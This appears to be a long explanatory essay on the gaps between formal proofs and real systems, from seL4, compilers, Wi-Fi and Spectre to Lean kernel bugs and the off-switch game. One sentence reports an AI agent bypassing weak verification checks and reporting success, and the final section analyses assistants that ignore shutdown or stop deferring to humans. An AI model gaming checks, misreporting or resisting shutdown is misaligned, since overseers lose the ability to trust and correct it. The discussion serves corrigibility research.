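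Most of the work was showing that each operation preserves facts that other operations rely on, for example that every link in a list points to the right kind of object. The team proved more than 150 such facts. Before the C proof began, student projects and work on moving the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

These results answer much of the criticism from De Millo and colleagues. A computer checks the proof, and a small independent program can check it again, so checking doesn't depend on people being willing to read it. The abstract specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation. Some changes still take a lot of work to verify. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify, but one feature that altered less than 5 percent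 of the code took about a year to verify, or 17 percent of the original proof effort.

The objection about specifications still partly holds. A scheduler that always left the processor idle would satisfy the abstract specification, so this step of the proof does not guarantee that any program ever runs. A scheduler that chose between A and B according to a secret bit would also satisfy it. A could then learn the bit by noticing when it ran, so a system can satisfy a specification that leaves choices open and still be insecure.

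microkerneldude's *Closing the gap* (2013), a blog post from the seL4 team, acknowledges that the 2009 proof had not established security or safety. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, later proved that a suitably configured seL4 prevents programs from passing information to each other without permission. They had to modify the kernel to achieve this, and their theorem does not cover every hidden channel.

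The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache management and about 1,200 lines of startup code were correct. It covered only one processor, with interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points.

### From C to machine code

In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) tried compiling seL4 with CompCert to avoid having to trust the compiler, but found this unsatisfactory. The two projects had defined the meaning of C separately, in different proof systems. Their definitions could disagree where a kernel has to break the C standard on purpose, and then the two theorems could not be combined. *seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) adds that CompCert's code is slower than GCC's.

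Sewell and colleagues instead let GCC compile the kernel and then proved that this particular output was correct. Their small example is a C function that returns (i + j)/2 for unsigned i and j. GCC turns it into three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the sum right by one bit, and return. One tool translates the instructions into a mathematical function, using a detailed model of ARM processors that researchers had tested against real chips. Another translates the C code into the same form.

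An automatic solver then looks for an input on which the two results differ. If it proves that none exists, the machine code matches the C code. In this example, both versions add in 32 bits and then halve, so they always agree, even when the sum overflows and the average is wrong. The comparison shows only that GCC preserved the meaning of the C code. The earlier proof has to show that this meaning is correct.

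Loops are harder because the solver can examine only a finite number of steps. If a loop runs at most four times, the tool writes out all four passes. For other loops, it searches for a relation between the variables in the C code and those in the machine code, and proves by induction that the relation holds on every pass.

| | First level of optimization | Second level of optimization |
|---|---|---|
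| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |

At the first level, the proof covers nearly all of the verified C code and took about an hour to run. Of the 26 functions it leaves out, 21 operate the hardware directly and were never part of the C proof, 3 contain nested loops and run only at startup, and 2 belong to an optional shortcut that includes hardware operations. Using this proof to remove the compiler from the trusted base means compiling seL4 at the first level instead of the usual second, which makes the kernel 15 to 20 percent slower.

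The result is also stronger than the original assumption in one respect, because neither GCC nor the team's definition of C has to follow the C standard, as long as the machine code matches that definition. However, users have to trust the ARM model, the comparison tool and the solvers. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on repeating the proof with more dependable tools.

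*seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced a similar result for RISC-V, the first 64-bit processor design to have one. Such proofs need maintenance, and by 2025 Spinale was rewriting the tool because both seL4 and GCC had changed. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness for only one platform, a 32-bit ARM board.

### Memory shared between processors

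Early proofs about programs running on several processors assumed sequential consistency, which Lamport defined in 1979. Under this condition, the processors' reads and writes happen one at a time, each program's operations stay in the order the program specifies, and every write is visible immediately. Real processors violate this condition to run faster.

Suppose two processors share the numbers x and y, both 0 at first. One sets x to 1 and then reads y, while the other sets y to 1 and then reads x. Under sequential consistency, at least one of them must read a 1. If x changes first, for example, the second processor reads x after the change and must find the 1. But an x86 processor, the kind in most PCs, first puts each write into a private queue called a store buffer and continues with its next instruction. Both writes can still be in the queues when the processors read, so both can read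 0.

Some classic algorithms use x and y as signals that a processor wants exclusive access to a file. Each processor sets its own signal and proceeds if it reads 0 from the other's. The proof that only one can proceed is correct for ideal memory but fails on x86, where both can read 0. A fence instruction between the write and the read restores the guarantee by making the processor wait until its buffer is empty, which slows the program somewhat.

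The manufacturers' manuals described this behavior in ambiguous prose. Peter Sewell and colleagues at Cambridge first built a formal model from the manuals, then found that real processors did things the model ruled out. Their replacement, x86-TSO (2009), gives each processor a first-in, first-out buffer for its writes. A processor reads its own most recent waiting write if there is one, and shared memory otherwise.

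Many existing proofs carried over to this model:

- **Programs on one processor** keep their guarantees, because a processor always sees its own writes in order. This includes the original seL4 proof.
- **Programs that protect all shared data with locks** behave as they would with ideal memory. Scott Owens proved a general condition for this in 2010. The lock itself still needs a proof that takes the buffers into account.
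- **Compilers** need new proofs, because moving a read past a write can matter to another processor. CompCertTSO, published in 2011, adapted CompCert to concurrent programs on x86.

Arm processors reorder memory operations more freely than x86 processors do. In 2021 Runzhou Tao and colleagues at Columbia University identified six conditions under which proofs about a kernel that assume no reordering also hold on Arm. The conditions restrict, among other things, how the kernel uses locks and fences and how it changes the tables that assign memory to programs. Tao's team showed that SeKVM, a version of Linux's software for running virtual machines, meets these conditions, so its existing security proofs also hold on Arm.

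The multicore version of seL4, which is unverified, uses one big lock to let only one processor into the kernel at a time. This lock needs special attention because a proof that assumes sequential consistency cannot detect errors in how its memory operations are ordered. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 12.0.0 Release*, from 2020, includes a fix for such an error.

### What seL4 still assumes in 2026

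Proofs now cover more of seL4 than they did in 2013. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the proof of confidentiality is complete for 64-bit Arm processors. The proof of correctness is also complete on RISC-V for a version that runs critical and less critical real-time programs together. The main remaining assumptions are:

| Part of the system | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Trusted, except where the proof extends to machine code |
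| Assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM | Reviewed by hand |
| Cache and address-translation management | Assumed correct |
| Startup code, about 1,200 lines | Unproved |
| Devices that access memory directly | Must be absent or behave correctly |
| Processor and memory chips | Must work as the model predicts |
| Several processor cores | Unproved |
| Leaks through timing | Outside the confidentiality theorem |

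The developers know how to remove several of these assumptions. They once proved the design of an earlier version of the startup code, and other groups have verified assembly code and hardware management. Combining such results in a single proof is the difficult part. The assumptions can still fail. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixes two faults that affected verified configurations, one in cache management and one in switching between programs.

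For multicore machines, the developers now plan to avoid most of the difficulty by using a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel, so each copy remains a program for one processor. Lewis (2024) presented this as a way for people to use several cores soon, with stronger assurance as the proofs progress. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the verification project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

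The multikernel also appears to be faster. Guangtao Zhu's poster in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) reports that the big lock can add about 50 percent to the overhead of critical operations, and that separate kernels avoid this increase. Using separate kernels also changes how programs move between cores and share resources, so developers may have to write multicore software differently.

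Timing is harder to include in the theorem. A program can time its own memory accesses to infer what another program has recently done with the shared cache. Heiser (2022) notes in *seL4 Research Update* that the big lock also creates large timing channels between cores.

The seL4 team is working on time protection, in which the kernel prevents programs from affecting each other's timing through shared hardware. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) discusses the obstacles to proving that this works. By September 2026 the team had found an approach that removed the main reason its changes kept breaking the existing correctness proofs, but verification was still in progress.

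## Verified systems put to the test, 2011 to 2026

Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, provided some of the earliest good evidence on how well verified software works in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of running such programs through 11 compilers, including CompCert, which Xavier Leroy had proved mostly correct.

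Each Csmith program has only one correct result, because it avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behavior in the C standard and does not depend on the 52 kinds of unspecified behavior. When it ends, it prints a checksum of its variables. Testers compile the same program with several compilers and compare the checksums, so they do not need to know the right one in advance. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has miscompiled the program, usually the one in the minority.

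This method found more than 325 new bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main free compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently compiled others incorrectly. The GCC version in one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison, so the compiled program evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

Six of CompCert's wrong-code errors were in the front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. The other two occurred because the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction, and CompCert sometimes reserved too much stack memory for the amount to fit. The assembler rejected the faulty instructions, so they never ran.

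Leroy then extended the proof to part of the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find errors that produced wrong code, after about six CPU-years of testing. All the other compilers had errors in the middle stages, which optimize programs and are covered by proof in CompCert. But Csmith does not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so the tests provide no evidence of how CompCert handles them.

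### Sixteen bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system stores copies of its data on several servers, and its protocol must keep the copies consistent when servers crash or messages go missing. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and ran it under difficult conditions, such as duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. They also spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols.

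| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash could lose data |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet still passed after a change that let it carry out a repeated request twice |
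| Protocols | 0 | – |

IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had none of the 11 linking-code bugs. Its developers did not consider the specification problem a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the verified systems had no protocol bugs, which suggests that the proofs were effective for the parts of the systems they covered.

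One of the 11 bugs crashed code that Coq had generated from a verified program. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests ran out of stack memory. The proof did not model stack memory, much as the textbook proof of binary search did not model the limited size of integers.

The theorem already covers every input to the proved code, so passing more tests cannot strengthen it. If that code fails a test, some assumption is false or the checker accepted a bad proof. For the trusted base, tests are often the main evidence, and they cover only the cases that someone tried. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It concentrates on the interface between verified and unverified code, which was typically only a few hundred lines.

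A specification also needs to be tested by breaking the program on purpose and checking that the verifier rejects the result. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of IronFleet's code. Depending on the function, the tool took between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to find a change that removed the protection against repeated requests but still passed verification.

### Red teams against the Little Bird

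Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against skilled attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, HACMS. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers had no physical access to the vehicles but received all the source code and design documents, and had six weeks for each assessment. The program assumed that the hardware was correct.

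| Test | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Code and documents | Serious vulnerabilities in all of them |
| Quadcopter, phase 1 | Code and documents | No break-in |
| Quadcopter and helicopter with seL4, phase 2 | Also full administrator rights in one partition | No escape from the partition and no effect on flight |

In the first test, the red team took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer. The team could also have crashed the original helicopter or sent it anywhere. The engineers then divided the software on the helicopter's mission computer into partitions, with seL4 controlling all communication between them. One partition ran ordinary Linux and the camera software, which the engineers expected to have vulnerabilities. Giving the red team full control of this partition simulated an attack that had already partly succeeded.

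*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on the project, describes a helicopter flight in February 2017 with a safety pilot on board. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance both attacked the mission computer. The attacks disabled some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. Most of the helicopter's code was unverified, and the argument that the whole system was secure remained informal. The engineers relied on seL4, which had been proven to keep partitions apart, to contain software they could not verify.

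*HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website, reports that nobody has yet hacked the system successfully. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the engineers with an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the program.

Some of these were in the specifications. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and attackers could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because the model of its braking was poor. Others were in the radio communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the program early on. In other cases, engineers who were not experts in verification overestimated what the tools guaranteed. None of this contradicts seL4's isolation theorem, but a ground vehicle can hit an obstacle even when its partitions are intact.

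### KRACK and the key installed twice

WPA2, the usual protection for Wi-Fi networks from the mid-2000s, starts each connection with a four-message handshake in which a device and a router agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford University proved that this key stays secret and that both sides can be sure who they share it with. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven broke WPA2 with an attack called KRACK, without invalidating the proof.

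After the third message, the device installs the key and sets a packet counter to zero. It encrypts each packet by adding a keystream, a string of bits that it calculates from the key and the counter. This is safe only if the device never repeats a counter value with the same key.

In the attack, someone within radio range blocks the fourth message, which the device sends to the router. The router gets no reply to its third message, so it sends that message again. The device then installs the same key a second time and resets the counter, so the next packets reuse old keystreams. Suppose the keystream is 1011 and the device uses it to encrypt both 0110 and 1100, adding bit by bit modulo 2. The ciphertexts are 1101 and 0111. When they are added, the keystream cancels out, leaving 1010, the sum of the two plaintexts. An attacker who can guess that the first plaintext was 0110 learns that the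 second was 1100.

The attack never reveals the key. The 2005 proof did not model when or how often the device installs the key, so it did not cover the counter. Some versions of Android and Linux were even more vulnerable because they erased the key from memory after installing it, then used an all-zero key on the second installation.

The main repair was to stop devices from reinstalling a key that is already in use. Updated devices still work with old ones, so the repair required little beyond distributing updates. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger modelled the protocol in Tamarin, the tool researchers had used to find a flaw in a draft of TLS 1.3. Their model includes the counters, repeated messages and key installation, and they proved the repaired protocol secure. A year later Vanhoef published FragAttacks, which exploit flaws in how Wi-Fi splits and combines packets,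 another part of the standard that the handshake proof had left out.

### Spectre and models of speculation

The HACMS program's assumption of correct hardware was common. In January 2018, less than a year after the helicopter flight, researchers published Spectre, an attack on speculative execution, a feature of nearly all fast processors. When a processor needs data that has not yet arrived to determine which instructions come next, it predicts them and continues. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results.

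Suppose a program holds a table of 16 numbers and checks that an index is below 16 before it reads the table. An attacker first supplies many valid indexes, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies an index that points to a secret byte elsewhere in memory. While the check is still pending, the processor reads the secret, say 83, and uses it to choose which of 256 blocks of memory to load next. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but block 83 stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 blocks, finds that block 83 is the fastest, and so learns the secret.

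A proof that this program never reads outside its table is correct for a machine that executes instructions one after another. A real processor keeps only results that match that model, but it also leaves traces in the cache that do not.

Researchers have since added speculative execution to the model. Spectector, which Marco Guarnieri and colleagues presented in 2020, analyzes programs as if the processor guessed wrong at every branch and kept executing for a limited number of instructions. It checks whether the memory addresses the program uses reveal more than they would without the wrong guesses. Guarnieri and colleagues used it to show that some major compilers had placed their protections against Spectre incorrectly.

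In a related approach, programmers prove that their code is constant-time even when the processor guesses wrongly. A group working on Jasmin, a language for verified cryptography, applied this to an entire experimental library in 2023. The protections slowed Kyber, the forerunner of ML-KEM, by less than 1 percent. The guarantee therefore survived with little slowdown for this kind of code, but it covers only the original form of Spectre, in which the processor guesses a branch wrongly. Other forms exploit wrong guesses about jump targets or whether a read depends on an earlier write, and they need their own models and protections.

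These models are also assumptions about hardware. In 2021 Guarnieri and others proposed writing them as contracts that list everything a processor may leak. Programmers can prove their code safe for any processor that fulfils the contract, and chip designers can prove or test that their chips fulfil it. Revizor, a tool from 2022, tests finished chips much as Csmith tests compilers, by running short random programs and looking for leaks that the contract does not allow. On Intel processors it rediscovered Spectre and several other known leaks and found new variants.

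A contract can still omit a hardware feature that leaks secrets. GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, exploits a prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors that scans data for values resembling memory addresses and loads the contents of those addresses in advance. The attack extracted keys from constant-time programs, including an implementation of Kyber. Neither ordinary constant-time proofs nor the usual models of speculative execution include this prefetcher.

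### Rounding errors in verified neural networks

Neural-network verifiers usually prove robustness, for example that changing the brightness of each pixel in a given image by up to 1 percent cannot change the network's answer. Many of these proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest.

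In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed that rounding errors can invalidate a proof that a neural network is robust. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just certify it as robust. They then found an altered image, within the certified limit, that the network misclassified because of rounding. The verifier was supposed to be exact, so no such image should have existed. The errors were very small, however, and occurred only for images that were barely certifiable.

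Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity found a more serious version of the problem in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They constructed networks that detect how the computer running them does its arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. A simplified example uses the sum 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216, which is exactly 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216, so a computer that works from left to right gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1. A network can be built to give correct answers when the result is 1 and wrong ones when it is 0, and a verifier that uses only the exact value will certify it.

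Szász and his coauthors misled every verifier they tested. Some of these tools allowed for rounding in their own calculations, which guarantees that their bounds contain the exact output. But the output on a real device can lie outside those bounds, because the device may add the numbers in another order or with lower precision. The attack requires someone to design the network dishonestly, so it is a serious problem for a buyer who relies on a verifier to check a supplier's network, and less serious for developers who check their own.

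Unlike many gaps between proofs and reality, rounding error can be quantified. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 products whose sizes total 100. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can change the sum by at most about 0.006, whatever the order of the additions. A verifier can widen its bounds by this amount at every neuron. For the dishonest switch, the numbers being added are so large that the margin is about 4. The bounds would include both 0 and 1, so the verifier would correctly fail to certify the network.

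Margins accumulate from layer to layer, so the verifier rejects some safe networks. The margin also depends on the device. If the device adds the same 1,000 products in 16-bit arithmetic, the margin grows from 0.006 to about 95, which is too large to be useful. Szász and his coauthors argue that guarantees for networks as they actually run are much harder to compute.

Networks that use only whole numbers avoid rounding errors, because computers add and multiply whole numbers exactly as long as the results fit in the number format. In 2020 Jia and Rinard also published a verifier for binarized networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values each. Its results apply to the running network as well as to its mathematical model. But binarized networks are usually less accurate on harder tasks.

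### Bugs that AI tools found in 2026

AI tools have made such gaps much easier to search for. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip, a data-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it would not learn the code was verified and give up.

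The agent started 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software with altered inputs to make it fail. In about 19 hours they ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times. The agent found two bugs, neither of them in the verified code:

- **Unverified code.** The part that opens ZIP archives believes whatever file size an archive declares. An archive of 156 bytes that claims to contain exabytes of data makes the program run out of memory and crash.
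- **Trusted base.** Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses, reserves 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reads data into a space that is far too small and overwrites other memory.

The runtime bug is the same kind of error as the overflow in binary search, but it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. If the runs had been independent random samples, the failure rate on such inputs would be below about 3 in 100 million, with 95 percent confidence. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, though, so a low failure rate on sampled inputs gives limited protection. For the properties the theorems cover, the proof is much stronger evidence than the test.

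In July, testers found errors in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step of a proof. An error there can let a false theorem pass, whereas errors in most other parts of Lean can at worst block a correct proof. Patrick Hulin found one of the kernel errors with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program could already get a false theorem accepted in simpler ways. Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, was not affected.

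Another kernel bug, which Ramana Kumar discovered, did get past Comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the user skybrian quotes the developers' account of the discovery. Kumar had used AI assistance to produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which he then published. The proof passed only because it exploited the bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers released a fix an hour after his report.

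Checking a proof with a second, independent program makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. The separate Lean proof checker nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Lean (2026) acknowledges this in the release notes for version 4.32.2.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug was in a function that extracts part of a text. When the starting position is enormous, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean has a command that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. By combining both results, Trail of Bits proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then used this contradiction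 to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The kernel was not at fault. A proof that uses this command adds the compiler to its trusted base, and Lean includes that assumption when a user lists the axioms a theorem depends on. People who check others' proofs can therefore reject such proofs if they look at the list.

Specifications remain the hardest part of a verified system to check by machine. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in libcrux, a verified cryptography library by the company Cryspen. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, and one was in a correctness proof that the documentation describes as complete. Shortly before, Cryspen had stated that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. The two companies are in a wider dispute, and this is Symbolic Software's account.

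*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar limit for code that an AI agent wrote and the program GNATprove checked. GNATprove could not detect some defects. Tests with known correct answers, trials with other software and human review of the specifications dealt with these defects. When the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and reported success.

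## The off-switch proof and its first counterexamples, 2016 to 2022

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) proved that an assistant has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it wants whatever the human wants and is unsure what that is. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), Stuart Russell, one of the 2016 paper's four authors, sees the result as an important step towards provably beneficial AI.

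The game lasts one round. The assistant is considering an action, such as booking a hotel, whose value U to the human may be positive or negative. It has three options:

- **Act** at once, which yields U. This includes disabling the switch or bypassing the human in any other way.
- **Wait**, which means telling the human about the plan. The human can then allow the action, which yields U, or switch the assistant off, which yields 0.
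- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.

Only the human knows U. The assistant chooses the option with the highest expected payoff for the human according to its prior.

Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If the assistant waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which yields 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 on average. The difference of 1.8 is the expected harm the human prevents.

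### Why waiting never loses

The general result, Theorem 1, has a short proof. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. In every possible case this is at least as good as both acting and switching off, so the average can't be lower than either. If the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

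The argument holds however confident the assistant is. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting yields 3.90 and waiting yields 3.96. But the argument requires the human's decision to depend on U. If a random process cut the assistant's power half the time instead, waiting would yield half of what acting yields.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 result on the value of information. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who maximizes expected payoff and is certain to update their probabilities correctly. Such a person can still make the choice they would have made without the information, and sometimes they can make a better one.

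Neth points out that the analogy is imperfect. An assistant that waits gets information but gives up the choice, because it cannot go ahead after a refusal. Giving up the choice does no harm if the human is always right.

### Humans who make mistakes

If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields 2.8(1 − e) − 1.8e, or 2.8 − 4.6e. This is more than the 1.0 from acting as long as e is below 1.8/4.6, about 39 percent. At 50 percent, the human's decision is no better than a coin toss, and waiting yields only 0.5.

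The example tolerates so much error because the assistant is quite unsure. The limit falls quickly as it becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting for a perfect human | Deference ends at an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

The last row illustrates a corollary in the 2016 paper, that an assistant certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational human. If it is sure that the action is worth 4, waiting yields 4(1 − e), so acting is better if the human might make a mistake, and waiting gains nothing even if the human is perfect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gets the same result with a different model of human error, in which random noise distorts the human's view of each option's value.

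People presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the human allow the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. In the worked example, the robot stops deferring when β reaches about 10.8. At that value, the human stops the good action 41 percent of the time and allows the bad one 36 percent of the time.

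For a prior that is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive how much waiting gains over the next best option:

σ² × (average slope of the human's approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the assistant)

The slope measures how strongly the chance of approval rises with U, and the second term is what the assistant would lose if the human overruled it at random. The assistant therefore gains from waiting only if it is unsure about U and the human's decisions track U. Both conditions fail in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off-switch.

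Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions about the shape of the prior and of the errors. The assistant's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. (The theorem as printed has one of these probabilities the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

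In the worked example, if the human never allows a bad action, the assistant does better by acting than by waiting only when the human wrongly stops more than 64 percent of good actions. If the human never stops a good action, waiting is better unless the human allows every bad one.

### Whether the assistant should always obey

If the human errs 45 percent of the time, waiting yields 0.73 and acting still yields 1.0, so the human is better off if the assistant doesn't wait. The guarantee of deference no longer holds, but Russell's guarantee that people are better off with the machine than without it still does, provided the assistant's probabilities are right. The main defence of the approach is that an assistant with calibrated uncertainty, meaning that things it considers 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, stops deferring only when deferring would do more harm than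 good on average.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) develops this argument for a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them. It proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. In the off-switch game, an assistant gets only one reply, so it can defer to a human who is often wrong. A robot that sees many orders can average out the mistakes, and it eventually knows the human's preferences well enough to recognize a bad order. In the long run, it obeys only the orders that are best for the human.

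This conclusion depends on the robot having the right model. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models had too few or too many features (aspects of an action that the human might care about). Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed too often, but still did better than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with missing features obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than a fully obedient one.

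Milli and colleagues also found a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one is the best choice under the preferences it would infer from that order alone. If the robot has the right features, nearly every order should pass this check. If many fail, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

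Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the assistant less sure than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value of its work, especially when it has many actions to choose from. An assistant that is completely unsure can't tell which action to propose.

### Carey's faulty assistant

Theorem 1 also assumes that the assistant's prior is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, relaxed this assumption and found cases in which the guarantee fails completely. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.)

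In Carey's main scenario, the assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The faulty assistant calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54, and makes no allowance for an error in its formula.

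The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it expects a payoff of at least 2. In half of these cases θ is 1 and the human loses 50. This loss occurs 5 percent of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected payoff. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 percent of cases contribute at most 1.9. The total is therefore negative, and the human would be better off without the assistant.

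Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the human can press after the assistant has chosen the risky action but before it does any harm. The button doesn't change the outcome. The faulty assistant ignores the instruction because it expects 2 or 54 from continuing and 0 from shutting down.

If engineers hard-code the assistant to shut down when told to, the human can recommend the safe action first and then order a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky one. An assistant that works properly yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can find a route around the point where the button works, it takes it, and the expected loss is 2.5 again. Rewarding the assistant for accepting shutdown, one of several designs that change its objective, causes other problems.

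The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to an assistant whose beliefs are wrong. In the language of formal verification, the assistant's entire prior and payoff formula are part of the trusted base, yet people need an off-switch most when one of these is wrong. Carey suggests putting shutdown in a small separate module that engineers could verify, and giving the assistant no reason to remove or avoid it, but leaves open how to do that.

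A prior can also be wrong for reasons other than a typing error. In the worked example, suppose the human errs 5 percent of the time and the assistant believes the action is good with probability 0.99, when the true figure is 0.7. With that prior, the assistant defers only if the human's error rate is below 1.5 percent, so it acts and earns 1.0 on average instead of the 2.57 it would earn by waiting. To defer to this human, it would have to give the bad outcome a probability of at least 3.4 percent. But designers can't use this figure as a safety margin unless they know how far the prior is from the truth, and if they knew that, they could correct the prior.

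The check Milli and colleagues proposed does not catch every error of this kind. Carey describes an assistant whose model treats a good action and a bad action as the same. The human always orders the good action, the assistant predicts every order correctly, and the check detects no error. When the trial period ends, the assistant performs the bad action every time.

The assistant's reasoning can also depart from the ideal. Neth notes that an assistant whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something because the evidence could mislead it. Updating probabilities exactly is NP-hard, so real assistants will only approximate it. If an assistant thinks there is any chance it will update wrongly, there is some situation in which it does better to refuse free information.

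### More than one round, and the price of asking

Real assistants do many tasks, so an assistant that is switched off misses future opportunities to help. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and has two possible actions, a and b. Action a is worth −1 each time, and b is worth +1. The assistant doesn't know these values. In the first round it proposes a, and the human switches it off.

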